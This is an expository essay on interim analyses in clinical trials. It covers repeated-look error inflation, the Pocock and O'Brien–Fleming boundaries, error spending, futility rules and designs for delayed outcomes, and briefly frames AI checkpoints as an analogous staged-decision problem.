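# Interim analysis with delayed effects, and what it implies for staged safety checkpoints in AI training and deployment

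## Repeated looks at trial data and the boundaries that correct for them

An interim analysis is a planned examination of the data before a trial or rollout is complete, after which the people in charge may stop or change it. Large clinical trials now routinely include them. Stopping early spares later patients a harmful treatment or brings an effective one to everyone else sooner. *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes*, a 2025 paper on plasma donation trials, adds that a trial that ends early costs less.

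Developers of AI systems also decide in stages, with checkpoints in training and release. In both settings, a review may come before the effect that matters has appeared. A drug may lengthen life only after a year of treatment, and harm from an AI system may come to light months after release. Whether a decision made that early can still be sound depends on the decision rule. Clinical statisticians developed detailed rules to solve an older problem, which is that repeatedly examining accumulating data makes a wrong conclusion more likely, even when effects appear immediately.

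### The terms of a test

In a trial that compares a new treatment with a placebo, the null hypothesis is that the new treatment is no better. The analyst assumes this until the data count strongly enough against it. Rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true is a type I error. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true, for example when the treatment lowers the death rate by a quarter. According to *Group Sequential Designs and Sample Size Re-estimation* (Jennison, 2024), regulators customarily accept a one-sided type I error rate of 2.5% in the last phase of drug testing. Sponsors usually plan for a power of 80% or 90%.

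The analyst summarizes the data with a Z statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If the null hypothesis is true, Z follows the standard normal distribution and exceeds 1.96 with a probability of 2.5%. A two-sided 5% test rejects the null hypothesis when Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, and a one-sided 2.5% test rejects it only when Z is above 1.96, so the boundaries below apply to both. If the treatment works, Z tends to grow with the size of the trial, and a trial with one analysis has 90% power when its expected Z is 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24.

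Statisticians measure how far a trial has progressed at an interim analysis by its information fraction, t, the share of the planned total statistical information that is available at that point. Statistical information is the reciprocal of the variance of the effect estimate. It grows with the number of patients who have an outcome if the trial estimates an average, and with the number of deaths or other events if it studies survival. *Clinical trials with interim analyses* (Asikanius, Hofner and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical trial that recruits 1,200 patients and plans to end at 385 events. A look after 257 events has an information fraction of two thirds, regardless of how many patients have been treated or how much time has passed.

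### Why uncorrected looks inflate the error

Suppose a treatment has no effect, and investigators run a two-sided 5% test halfway through the trial and again at the end, planning to declare success if either result is significant. SISCER's *Interim Monitoring*, lecture notes from a University of Washington summer school in biostatistics, gives their actual type I error rate as 8.3%. The rate rises to 14.2% with five equally spaced looks and 19.3% with ten. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives 37% for a hundred looks and 53% for a thousand. The probability of a false positive approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit.

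These figures would be higher if each look used fresh data. Two independent tests at 5% give at least one false positive with probability 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. (PANDA's *Group Sequential Design (GSD)*, an online guide to adaptive trials, quotes 9.75% for repeated looks at one trial, but that figure applies to independent tests.) In a real trial, the final analysis includes all the data from the halfway analysis, so false positives at the two looks tend to occur together. Each test gives a false positive in 5% of trials, and at least one does in 8.3%, so both must do so in about 1.7%. If the investigators waited, roughly two thirds of the false positives at halfway would therefore no longer be significant at the end.

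The overlap also makes the Bonferroni correction, the most familiar correction for multiple tests, too strict here. It divides the permitted error by the number of tests, which is valid however the tests are related. For two looks, it sets the level at 2.5% each. As the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* points out, the dependence between the looks allows 2.94% each, and the gap widens as looks are added.

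| Equally spaced looks | Type I error, each at 5% | Same, if looks were independent | Bonferroni level per look | Exact common level per look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% | 2.50% | 2.94% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 14.3% | 1.67% | 2.21% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% | 1.00% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% | 0.50% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% | 0.25% | 0.75% |

Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated in 1969 how much repeated looks inflate the false-positive rate, and McPherson presented the problem to doctors in a two-page note in 1974. Trial investigators were slow to adopt corrections. Pocock reports a survey of 40 cancer trials from the 1970s in which 33 had already analysed their results midway. Of the 38 investigators who answered a question on stopping rules, 22 had none. In *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on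 sequential analysis* (James Lind Library, 2025), Gluud and Thorlund attribute the delay to scarce computing power, slow data handling and about two decades of debate over which correction was best. American and European regulators endorsed pre-specified corrections in 1998.

### How successive looks are related

An exact correction needs the joint distribution of the statistics at all the looks. Let the trial plan for N observations, each normal with mean δ (the treatment effect) and variance 1, and let Sₙ be the sum of the first n. Then t = n/N, and two statistics describe the state of the trial:

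Z(t) = Sₙ/√n  and  B(t) = Sₙ/√N = √t · Z(t).

Z(t) is the ordinary test statistic at the look. B(t), which statisticians call the B-value, is the running sum on a scale that makes it equal to Z at the end. Write θ for the expected Z at the end of the trial. The values at the successive looks are jointly normal, with

- mean θ√t and variance 1 for Z(t), and correlation √(s/t) between Z(s) and Z(t) for s earlier than t;
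- mean θt and variance t for B(t), and covariance s between B(s) and B(t).

B also has independent increments, because the change from one look to the next comes only from new observations, which are independent of the old ones. Z lacks this property because each new Z averages old data with new. Z at the halfway look has a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, with Z at the final analysis.

SISCER and Jennison both stress that, in large samples, this joint distribution holds for comparisons of means and proportions, standard survival tests, and models fitted by maximum likelihood, provided that one measures information correctly. The same boundaries can therefore be used for all of them.

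With independent increments, the computation can proceed one look at a time, using a recursion described in *Interim analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994). The recursion starts with the distribution of the running sum at the first look, cuts off the part beyond the critical value, and records its probability. The remaining part describes the trials that continue. The recursion then adds the random contribution of the next group of patients, cuts again at the next critical value, and continues in this way to the last look. The recorded probabilities add up to the type I error when θ = 0 and to the power when θ is the planned effect.

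### The Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries

A stopping boundary is the value that the test statistic must cross at an interim analysis for the trial to stop. Control of the type I error places one condition on the critical values c₁, …, c_K of a trial with K looks:

P(Z₁ ≥ c₁, or Z₂ ≥ c₂, …, or Z_K ≥ c_K, when θ = 0) = α.

Stallard and colleagues (2020) observe in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* that one equation does not determine K boundary values. The designer therefore has to choose the boundary's shape.

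In 1977, Stuart Pocock set the critical value at every look to the same constant, c, and solved the equation for c by numerical integration. For a one-sided error of 2.5%, c is 2.178 with two looks, 2.413 with five and 2.555 with ten. A Bonferroni correction for five looks would give 2.576.

In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming instead held the critical B-value constant. The trial stops when B(t) ≥ c, which is equivalent to Z(t) ≥ c/√t because Z(t) = B(t)/√t. The critical value for Z at look i of K is therefore c√(K/i). For five looks, the equation gives c = 2.040, so the first critical value is 2.040 × √5 = 4.56.

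| Look | Information fraction | Pocock: critical Z | Pocock: one-sided p | O'Brien–Fleming: critical Z | O'Brien–Fleming: one-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.413 | 0.0079 | 4.56 | 0.0000025 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.413 | 0.0079 | 3.23 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.413 | 0.0079 | 2.63 | 0.0042 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.413 | 0.0079 | 2.28 | 0.0113 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.413 | 0.0079 | 2.04 | 0.0207 |

An older, cruder rule, proposed by J. L. Haybittle in 1971, helps to explain the O'Brien–Fleming shape. Haybittle's rule stops a trial early only if Z exceeds 3, and tests at the usual 1.96 at the end. Because the threshold drops so suddenly, a trial can count as unproven with a Z of 2.9 at the next-to-last look, then count as proven at the end after Z has fallen to 2.1. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary prevents this, because a trial that is short of c on the B scale can cross it only if the new data, taken by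 themselves, favour the treatment. SISCER describes it as the steepest falling boundary with that property.

A trial with Pocock's boundary must plan for more patients than one with O'Brien and Fleming's, but it stops sooner if the treatment works. In SISCER's example, which compares two averages with 90% power, a trial without interim analyses needs 165 patients in each arm. With four looks, it needs 168 under O'Brien–Fleming-type limits and 195 under Pocock-type limits. Pocock's limits require more patients because most of the power lies in the final analysis, where their critical value is far above 1.96. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter of an online textbook, considers trials with three looks in which the planned effect is real. The probability of stopping at the first look is 39% with Pocock's boundary and less than 6% with O'Brien and Fleming's. The average size of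 the trial is 72% of that of a single-analysis trial with Pocock's boundary and 80% with O'Brien and Fleming's.

Most of the reduction in average sample size comes from the first interim look. In Pocock's tables for 90% power, one interim analysis cuts the average by 22% when the effect is real. Five looks in total cut it by 31% and twenty by 33%, while the maximum sample size keeps rising.

Pocock tried his rule on data from a finished trial of two drug combinations, CP and CVP, against advanced lymphoma, with a look after about every 25 patients. At the first look, tumours had shrunk in 3 of 14 patients on CP and 5 of 11 on CVP. By the third, the difference had almost gone, with 18 of 40 against 17 of 36. At the fifth it was back, with 23 of 67 against 31 of 59. This last comparison has a Z of 2.06, which is significant at 5% in an ordinary test but falls short of Pocock's boundary of 2.413.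 He judged the superiority of CVP interesting but inconclusive. The same data would have crossed the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, which ends at 2.04. Either boundary holds the type I error at 5%, but only for investigators who choose it before seeing the data.

A boundary does not prevent overestimates of the effect, either. Trials that stop early are disproportionately those in which chance made the treatment look better than it is. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* simulates trials with ten looks and a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations. Among the trials that reached significance, the average estimate was 0.53. When a trial stops early, the true effect is therefore likely to be smaller than the one reported.

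### Error spending

Both boundaries assume that the number of looks is fixed and that the same amount of information accrues between looks. In practice, committees meet when their members are available. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which gave propranolol or a placebo to 3,837 patients after a heart attack, had planned seven looks with an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. At the sixth, Z was 2.82 against a critical value of 2.23, and the monitoring board ended the trial almost a year early. Critics then pointed out that the board had met by the calendar rather than at equal numbers of deaths, and asked what the boundary would have been if the board had called an extra meeting. DeMets and Lan recount that these questions led them to a more flexible method, which they published in 1983.

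They proposed fixing in advance how quickly a trial uses up its type I error, instead of fixing the critical values. An error spending function α\*(t) gives the total type I error a trial may have used by information fraction t. It starts at 0 and reaches α at t = 1. At each look, the analyst computes t from the data so far and finds the critical value that makes the probability of having crossed at this look or any earlier one equal to α\*(t). The calculation does not use future looks, so the analyst does not need to know when they will happen.

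One of their two functions imitates O'Brien and Fleming, and one can derive it by letting the number of looks grow without limit. B(t) then becomes a Brownian motion, a continuous random path. Under the null hypothesis, a path that has just reached a level c is as likely to finish above it as below. The probability of having reached c by time t is therefore twice the probability of standing above c at time t, or 2{1 − Φ(c/√t)}, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. To make this equal 0.025 at t = 1, c must be 2.2414. The function is

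α\*(t) = 2{1 − Φ(2.2414/√t)}.

With five looks, the constant can be lower, at 2.04, because a path can cross the boundary and return between looks without being seen. For a look halfway through the trial, 2.2414/√0.5 = 3.170. A standard normal variable exceeds 3.170 with probability 0.00076, and doubling that gives about 0.0015, so the trial has used 6% of its permitted error by then. If this is the first look, the critical value is 2.96, the Z with an upper-tail probability of 0.0015.

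The function that imitates Pocock is α\*(t) = α ln{1 + (e − 1)t}. *Spending functions*, part of a guide to the gsDesign software, confirms that it gives 0.0155 at the halfway point. That is 62% of the total and ten times the O'Brien–Fleming figure. Other families have one parameter that controls how quickly the error is spent. In αt^φ, for example, a larger φ leaves more of the error for the end.

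SISCER applies the method to a survival trial planned for 200 deaths with a one-sided error of 0.025. The first look happens to come at the 58th death, so t = 0.29, the permitted error is 0.00003 and the critical value is 4.00. The second look comes at the 110th death, where t = 0.55 and the cumulative permitted error is 0.0025. The critical value is now 2.81, which has to be found by computer because it depends on the chance of having crossed the boundary at the first look. At the 200th death the critical value is 1.97, barely above the value for a trial with no interim looks.

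This flexibility requires that the timing of the looks not depend on the results. DeMets and Lan report that breaking this condition usually does little harm. With the common spending functions, more than doubling the frequency of looks once a strong trend appears barely changes the type I error, but deliberately abusing a badly shaped function can double it.

The denominator of t needs as much care as the numerator, because the planned total is a forecast or a decision that people can revise. PANDA describes a trial of the drug sabizabulin in patients in hospital with COVID-19. The plan was for 300 patients with an interim analysis at 150, so t was 0.5 and the two-sided threshold was 0.003. Ten days before that analysis, with 198 patients already enrolled, the planned total was reduced to 210. This raised t at 150 patients to 0.71 and the threshold to 0.016. The trial stopped for efficacy,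 but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doubted that the evidence was sufficient, partly because the trial was small and the placebo group had a high death rate.

### Futility rules

A trial can also stop because success looks unlikely. A futility rule sets a lower limit a at each look, and if Z falls below it, the trial ends without rejecting the null hypothesis. There are economic as well as ethical reasons for such rules. Jennison calculates that, averaged over the cases of no effect and the planned effect, the best one-sided designs need 73% of the information of a single-analysis trial with two looks and 59% with five.

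Any futility rule that investigators follow lowers both the power and the type I error. It stops some trials that would have recovered from a bad start and ended in a rejection of the null hypothesis, whether or not the treatment works. In the hypothetical trial that Asikanius and colleagues describe, the monitoring committee recommends stopping if the treated group is doing no better than the control group at a third of the information, or less than 10% better at two thirds. This rule lowers the power from 80% to 78%.

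What the designer does with the fall in type I error separates binding from non-binding rules. Under a binding rule the designer takes it back by lowering the upper boundary. In Jennison's notation, the upper critical value b₂ at the second look solves

P(a₁ < Z₁ < b₁ and Z₂ > b₂, when θ = 0) = α\*(t₂) − α\*(t₁),

which counts only trials that stayed above a₁. Under a non-binding rule the designer leaves a₁ out of the equation and computes the upper boundary as if no futility rule existed.

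To see roughly what sizes are involved, we can start with a trial that has 90% power and one final test at a one-sided 2.5% level, then add a single futility look at halfway. The trial stops at that look if Z is below 1, and it cannot stop early for success.

| Futility rule | Final critical Z | Type I error if obeyed | Type I error if always ignored | Power if obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 | – | 2.5% | 90% |
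| Non-binding | 1.96 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 85% |
| Binding | 1.85 | 2.5% | 3.2% | 86% |

The binding version recovers about one percentage point of power, but the committee gives up its discretion, because letting a trial continue below the limit would leave the type I error uncontrolled. Committees want that discretion because they look at side effects, other outcomes and news from other trials as well as at Z, which is why Asikanius and colleagues generally prefer non-binding rules. They also warn that "non-binding" can mean either that the committee is free to continue or that the designer has not loosened the efficacy boundary. The freedom to continue is harmless to the type I error only if the boundary has not been loosened.

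In this example, the investigators could recover the five points of power lost to the non-binding rule by enlarging the trial or making the futility limit more lenient, but not by changing the upper boundary. Both remedies rely on a forecast of what results an effective treatment would show halfway through the trial.

### What the boundaries take for granted

That forecast is in the formula for the mean of the B-value, θt. The expected path is a straight line, so a treatment that will succeed should show about half its final value at half the information. The power calculations and futility limits described above all assume this line. It holds only if the data include the outcomes of the patients treated so far and the treatment works as well early as late. The first condition fails when a look leaves out pipeline patients, who have been treated but whose outcomes are not yet known. The second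 fails when the effect begins only after some time.

Statisticians had some doubts about this from the start. One reason the heart attack trial used the O'Brien–Fleming boundary was that early patients do not always resemble later ones, and a high early limit makes it harder to stop a trial hastily. The limit reduces the risk of reading too much into early data, but it cannot supply information missing from those data. When the board stopped the trial, it knew that propranolol worked for about three years. Doctors also needed to know whether patients should take it for five years or longer, and stopping left that question open.

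The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s showed a related gap, which is that a boundary does not correct for the choice of outcome. Regulators had approved the trial's drugs because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, an effect that doctors could observe quickly, and many doctors were so sure of the benefit that they thought a placebo group unethical. In April 1989 the trial's board found 48 sudden deaths and cardiac arrests, 35 of them among patients on the drugs. The board had first expected 425 such events by the end of the trial but now expected 300, so the information fraction was only 48/300, or 0.16. The z-statistic was −3.22, beyond the boundary for harm of −2.97, and the board took two of the three drugs out of the trial. The boundary detected the harm with little data because the trial counted deaths. A trial that counted irregular heartbeats could have applied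 the same boundary correctly and found in favour of the drugs.

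## Outcomes that are measured late

A delayed outcome is one that investigators measure, or learn about, some time after a patient receives the treatment. Many trials have one by design. A cholesterol trial may take its decisive blood sample after four weeks, a stroke trial may score patients' independence after 90 days, and a trial of a drug to prevent bone fractures may count fractures over the next five years. Slow reporting and data cleaning add to the delay. Recruitment usually continues in the meantime, so each interim analysis takes place with a pipeline of treated patients whose outcomes are not yet known.

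With a pipeline, the information fraction no longer shows how many people the trial has exposed. Asikanius and colleagues give the example of a trial that plans for 100 patients and holds an interim analysis when 60 of them have reached their final measurement at week 26. By then, 80 patients have enrolled and received the treatment or the placebo. The information fraction is 0.6, but stopping now spares only 20 patients.

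Pocock noted in 1978 that interim analysis is harder when outcomes are delayed, as when a tumour takes weeks to respond to a drug. He suggested assessing each patient after a fixed period, say three months, and accepting that more patients would enter the trial in the meantime. If the trial then stopped, the results from these later patients, once they completed treatment, might make a significant difference less significant. He did not expect this to be a serious problem unless the delay was unduly long.

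### Pipeline data and overrunning

Statisticians also use the term "overrunning", in two senses. Whitehead, Bollard and colleagues (2003), in *Incorporating data received after a sequential trial has stopped*, apply it to any data that arrive after a trial has met its stopping criterion, which happens mainly when the outcome takes a long time to measure. Asikanius and colleagues use it only when an analysis contains more information than planned, for example because more patients died before the cutoff date than forecast. They use "pipeline" for patients whose outcomes are still to come.

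The narrower usage is helpful because the two kinds of data have to be handled differently. If every patient's outcome arrives after 26 weeks, the designer can predict the size of the pipeline and build it into the stopping rule. Analysts can deal with an accidental surplus only after it occurs, by recomputing the boundary for the information available.

Regulators have not made the distinction clearly. The European Medicines Agency, in its paper on adaptive designs, covers both under "overrunning" and asks for decisions based on all the available data. Asikanius and colleagues point out that this could mean "unrejecting" a null hypothesis that the trial had already rejected. The agency also says that decisions should rest on estimates of the effect and not on p-values alone, so sponsors don't know what would happen in such a case.

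### A result that weakens after the trial has stopped

*Group sequential tests for delayed responses* (Hampson and Jennison, 2013) illustrates the problem with a cholesterol trial. At the first interim analysis, the test statistic Z is 2.4, above the boundary of 2.3, and recruitment stops. About 16 patients have been recruited but don't yet have results. When their results arrive, Z falls to 2.1, and it is unclear whether the investigators can still claim that the drug works.

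The late results may favour the drug even though Z fell. Suppose that the first analysis had 28 outcomes, as in a design that Hampson and Jennison work out for this trial. For Z to go from 2.4 to 2.1, the 16 late outcomes must have a Z of about 0.3 by themselves, which is slightly in the drug's favour. The B-value, which adds up the evidence, has therefore risen. Z falls because the estimated effect has shrunk proportionally more than its standard error. From 2.4, we would expect Z to fall to 1.9 if the drug had no effect and to rise to about 2.8 if it had the planned effect.

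Ignoring the late results would control the type I error, because the boundary of 2.3 was calculated for the first 28 outcomes. But it would mean treating 16 people and then discarding their results. Statisticians therefore looked for ways to include the late data.

T. W. Anderson made the first attempt in 1964. He showed that the final choice between two hypotheses should depend on the likelihood ratio computed from all the data, including those that arrive late. To decide when to stop, he borrowed a rule designed for immediate outcomes. He called finding the best stopping rule an interesting but difficult problem that "shall not be studied here".

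John Whitehead proposed the deletion method in 1992. The statistician computes the boundary as if the analysis that stopped the trial had never happened and the next one had come when the pipeline was complete. The method is simple, but it creates what the statisticians Faldum and Hommel called a double hurdle. The trial must cross one boundary to stop and then be above another after the late data arrive. Suppose a drug has the planned effect and its trial stops exactly on the boundary of 2.3 after 28 outcomes. If Z must again be at least 2.3 after 16 more, a rough calculation shows that the trial will fail about one time in four.

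A third approach keeps the two parts of the data separate. Hall and Ding (2008), in *Sequential tests and estimates after overrunning based on p-value combination*, convert the p-value from the stopped trial and the p-value from the late data into Z values and add them with weights:

Z = w₁z(p₁) + w₂z(p₂), where w₁² + w₂² = 1.

The squared weights are normally proportional to the information in each part. Hall and Ding developed the combination method after the deletion method gave an odd answer in a trial of implanted defibrillators. The trial crossed its boundary with a two-sided p-value of 0.0084, and the late data then favoured the defibrillator even more strongly. The deletion method still gave 0.0084, while the combination method gave 0.0009. With checks as frequent as the trial's weekly ones, the deletion method cannot give a smaller p-value than the one at the crossing, however good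 the late data are.

In general, though, both methods lose power. Hampson and Jennison report that in a 2003 comparison by Whitehead and colleagues, when the pipeline was modest, the deletion method had less power than a test that ignored the late data. With a large pipeline, the late data increased power, but only a little for the number of extra patients. The combination method lost more power than the deletion method when the pipeline was moderate. Hall and Ding attribute the loss to an imbalance in reversals, since late data can easily overturn an early success but seldom rescue a trial that has stopped for futility. They suggest giving the late data less weight, but this also removes some of the reason for including them.

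### Separate boundaries for stopping and for deciding

In all these repairs, a rule made for immediate outcomes stops the trial, and the late data come as a complication. Hampson and Jennison plan for the pipeline from the outset. Their test separates the decision to stop recruiting from the decision about the treatment:

1. At interim analysis k, the statistician computes Zₖ from the outcomes known so far. Recruitment stops if Zₖ is at or above an upper limit uₖ, or at or below a lower limit lₖ. Otherwise it continues to the next analysis.
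2. Once recruitment has stopped, it cannot restart. The investigators wait until every pipeline patient has an outcome.
3. They then hold a decision analysis. The statistician computes a new statistic, Z̃ₖ, from all the patients recruited, and rejects the null hypothesis if Z̃ₖ is at least cₖ.
4. If recruitment never stops early, the only decision analysis comes when the last planned patient has an outcome.

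Crossing uₖ is therefore not yet a finding that the treatment works, and a trial that stops at lₖ can still end in success.

The probability of stopping at analysis k and then rejecting the null hypothesis is

ψₖ(θ) = P(recruitment continued past analyses 1 to k − 1; Zₖ ≤ lₖ or Zₖ ≥ uₖ; Z̃ₖ ≥ cₖ),

where θ is the true effect. For the last stage, the condition on Zₖ drops out. The type I error is the sum of these probabilities over all the stages when θ = 0, and the designer chooses the limits so that the sum is 2.5%. The power is the same sum at the planned effect. The calculation needs no new theory. The data at a decision analysis contain all the data from the interim analysis before it, so the statistics have the same joint distribution as in an ordinary group sequential trial, with independent increments.

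There are many ways to choose the limits. In one version, based on error spending, the designer sets uₖ as usual and then chooses cₖ so that reversals in the two directions are equally likely when the treatment has no effect:

P(Zₖ ≥ uₖ and Z̃ₖ < cₖ) = P(Zₖ ≤ lₖ and Z̃ₖ ≥ cₖ).

Both sides count only trials that were still recruiting at analysis k. The late data now remove false positives exactly as often as they add them. The probability of a false positive at this stage therefore equals the probability of crossing uₖ, which is the error probability the designer meant to allow.

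The same equation can resolve the cholesterol puzzle. Suppose the plan was to stop recruitment at the first analysis if Z was above 2.3 or below 0, with 28 outcomes known and 16 to come. The equation then gives a decision boundary of about 1.35, so a final Z of 2.1 is a clear success. The boundary can be this low because only trials with a Z above 2.3 or below 0 at the first analysis reach this decision analysis. A useless drug has a 1.1% probability of passing 2.3 at the first analysis, and the same probability of success after the wait. Hampson and Jennison recognise that a claim based on a Z below 1.96 may be unacceptable in practice. They find that requiring at least 1.96 at every decision analysis, which a Z of 2.1 would satisfy, hardly changes the efficiency of their designs.

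Investigators can calculate cₖ after the late data are in, as long as the amount of late data does not depend on the interim result. They can therefore use the method even after an unexpected surplus. Hampson and Jennison recommend saying so in a standard sentence in the trial protocol, because critics may otherwise suspect that the investigators picked whichever method gave the better p-value.

### A worked design

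For the cholesterol trial, Hampson and Jennison assume that four patients join each week and that each outcome takes four weeks to observe. With a one-sided error rate of 2.5% and 90% power, a trial with a single analysis needs 86 patients. Their design allows up to 96, who take 24 weeks to recruit. During recruitment, 16 patients are always in the pipeline.

| Stage | Outcomes known when recruitment may stop | Outcomes known at the decision |
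|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 44 |
| 2 | 54 | 70 |
| 3 | – | 96 |

The limits are chosen to minimise the average number of patients over a range of possible true effects centred on half the planned effect. That average is 68.6, which is 20% less than 86. The expected number of patients is highest when the drug has about two thirds of the planned effect. It is then 77.6, compared with 69.7 if outcomes were immediate. The chance that the late data reverse the conclusion suggested at the interim analysis is never more than about 1%.

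### What the delay costs

The loss from delay depends mainly on r, the delay in measuring an outcome divided by the time needed to recruit the maximum number of patients. In the cholesterol trial, r is 4/24, or one sixth. If recruitment is steady, r is also the share of the maximum sample that has been recruited but not yet measured.

With no delay, the best designs with two, three and five analyses need 23.5%, 29.6% and 33.7% fewer patients than a single-analysis trial. When r reaches 0.25, about half of that saving is lost. The table gives Hampson and Jennison's results for three analyses. One column shows a standard design, optimised for immediate outcomes, in which investigators ignore the late data but still count the patients they come from. The other shows the best design of the new kind.

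| Delay ratio r | Patients saved, standard design | Patients saved, best delayed-response design |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| 0.1 | 21.8% | 22.3% |
| 0.2 | 14.0% | 16.5% |
| 0.3 | 6.1% | 12.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.8% | 8.5% |

The loss has two causes. When outcomes take a long time, the trial has already recruited a large part of its maximum by the first analysis, and no rule can undo that. The pipeline patients' results also rarely change the conclusion. The next table shows how often they do in designs with one interim analysis.

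| Delay ratio r | No effect: false success corrected | No effect: false success created | Planned effect: missed success recovered | Planned effect: true success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| 0.3 | 0.44% | 0.18% | 1.16% | 0.47% |
| 0.5 | 1.50% | 0.40% | 4.16% | 0.93% |

The late data matter most in close cases. When r is 0.3 and a trial stops exactly on the upper limit, the late data overturn the apparent success 54% of the time if the drug has no effect, but only 4% of the time if it has the planned effect.

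These figures also show that using the late data selectively raises the type I error. Suppose investigators count every crossing of the upper limit as a success, whatever the pipeline data show, but still accept a late success after a futility stop. They then keep the false successes that the late data should have corrected, and the type I error rises from 2.5% to 2.9% when r is 0.3 and to 4.0% when r is 0.5.

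Most trials with interim analyses still use rules made for immediate outcomes, where the loss can be larger. In *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay*, Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason (2023) calculated the loss for standard designs with two to five analyses. Once the delay exceeds a quarter of the recruitment period, at least half of the expected saving is lost. Large trials tend to open their hospitals gradually, so patients arrive faster as time goes on and the pipeline grows, which increases the loss. With 24 months of steady recruitment and a delay of only two months, a trial loses between 21% and 34% of the saving, depending on the number of analyses. If the recruitment rate rises throughout, the loss is between 31% and 47%.

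Mukherjee and colleagues also examined a registered trial of agomelatine, added to antipsychotic drugs, for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia. The plan was to recruit 220 people in seven months and measure their symptoms after 24 weeks. The registration does not give the number of analyses, but the sample size is consistent with three analyses and an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. The first analysis would need outcomes from 74 people. By the time those were known, the other 146 would have joined, so stopping could not have reduced the number recruited. A trial with a single analysis would have needed 214 people, six fewer.

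For long delays, they advise moving the first analysis later, since designs with early analyses can lose the most. Investigators can also shrink the pipeline. Faster data cleaning reduces r directly. Hampson and Jennison cite a trial in which halving the recruitment rate and measuring the outcome at 12 weeks instead of 26 would cut the pipeline from 208 patients to 48. But slower recruitment postpones the answer, and the outcome at 12 weeks may not be the one doctors care about.

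Interim analyses remain useful when the aim is to save time. A trial with a single analysis also has to wait for its last outcomes, so the delay lengthens both kinds of trial by about the same amount. Hampson and Jennison consider a stroke trial in which an outcome takes 120 days, including data cleaning, and r is 0.3. A single-analysis trial would last 484 days. A group sequential design chosen purely for speed, which allows an immediate verdict when the interim result is extreme, would last 360 days on average. That saves 124 days, compared with the 123 days such a design would save if outcomes were immediate.

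### Whether the complex designs are worth it

Schüürhuis, Wassmer and colleagues (2024), in *Two-stage group-sequential designs with delayed responses*, asked whether the new tests benefit trialists enough to justify the extra effort. They compared a standard design that leaves out the late data with two designs that use them. One was the error-spending version described above. The other was a later variant in which a trial succeeds only if it crosses the upper limit and then reaches 1.96 after the wait, so a success can never follow a futility stop. Across their scenarios, the designs' overall power differed by at most two percentage points.

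One example is a schizophrenia trial that enrolls up to 690 patients, at eight a week, and measures each patient's outcome after 26 weeks. At the interim analysis, 200 patients have outcomes and another 208 are in the pipeline, meaning they have enrolled but don't have outcomes yet.

| Design | Upper limit for stopping | Decision boundary after the wait | Power | Expected patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
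| Standard, late data ignored | 2.32 | – | 72.2% | 601 |
| Error-spending version | 2.32 | 1.58 | 73.9% | 601 |
| Variant requiring two successes | 1.82 | 1.96 | 73.7% | 569 |

In the error-spending version, results from 208 additional patients raise the power by less than two points. The first two designs in the table stop recruitment under the same conditions, so they need the same number of patients, and the late data can only affect the verdict. Hampson and Jennison also optimise the conditions for stopping, which explains why their best delayed-response design saves twice as many patients as a standard one at a similar delay ratio. In the variant in the last row, recruitment can stop at 1.82 instead of 2.32 because a second test follows, and the expected number of patients falls by 32 with no loss of power compared with the standard design. Most of the practical gain therefore comes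 from stopping recruitment sooner when a check is still to come.

Schüürhuis and colleagues conclude that the better arguments for these designs are regulatory and ethical. Patients who accept the risks of a trial should have their results counted, and a rule written in advance prevents disputes over what a fall from 2.4 to 2.1 means. They also warn that doctors and patients may take a stop in recruitment as a sign that the drug has succeeded or failed, when the decision is still weeks or months away.

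### Help from an earlier measurement

Pipeline patients can sometimes contribute to an interim analysis through an earlier measurement. In the fracture trial, the outcome of interest is a fracture within five years, but doctors also measure bone density after one year. If the two are correlated, patients who have only the bone density measurement can still add information.

With this method, the statistician first estimates the long-term treatment effect at the interim analysis from the patients who have both early and late measurements. The statistician then checks whether the early difference between treatment and placebo is larger in this group than among all patients measured so far. If it is, the group probably shows too large an effect by chance, and the statistician lowers the long-term estimate in proportion to the correlation between the early and late measurements.

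Let τ be the correlation between the two measurements, and let x be the number of patients with only the early measurement for each patient with both. Hampson and Jennison's formula for the information implies that a patient with only the early measurement counts as a fraction

ξ = τ² / {1 + x(1 − τ²)}

of a fully observed patient. With τ² = 0.8 and equal numbers in the two groups, ξ is 0.67. With τ² = 0.5 it is only 0.33, so a moderate correlation recovers rather little.

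For a fracture trial with ten years of recruitment, r is 0.5. If a design with five analyses ignores bone density, it needs on average 93.5% as many patients as a trial with a single analysis. Using bone density lowers this to 90.4% with a correlation of strength 0.7, and to 85.9% with one of strength 0.9. These reductions are useful in a setting where interim analyses otherwise achieve little, but they require a very good early measurement.

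The method's assumptions are weaker than they may seem. The correlation τ means that, within a treatment group, patients whose bones are denser after a year tend to have fewer fractures later. It does not imply that a drug which increases bone density prevents fractures. The drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial had been approved on a claim of that stronger kind. The method does not need such a claim, because the early measurements only help to decide when to stop recruiting. At the decision analysis, every patient has a long-term outcome, and the early measurements no longer affect the estimate. The method does require that the patients measured so far resemble those still waiting, and that the relation between the two measurements is roughly linear and equally strong in both treatment groups.

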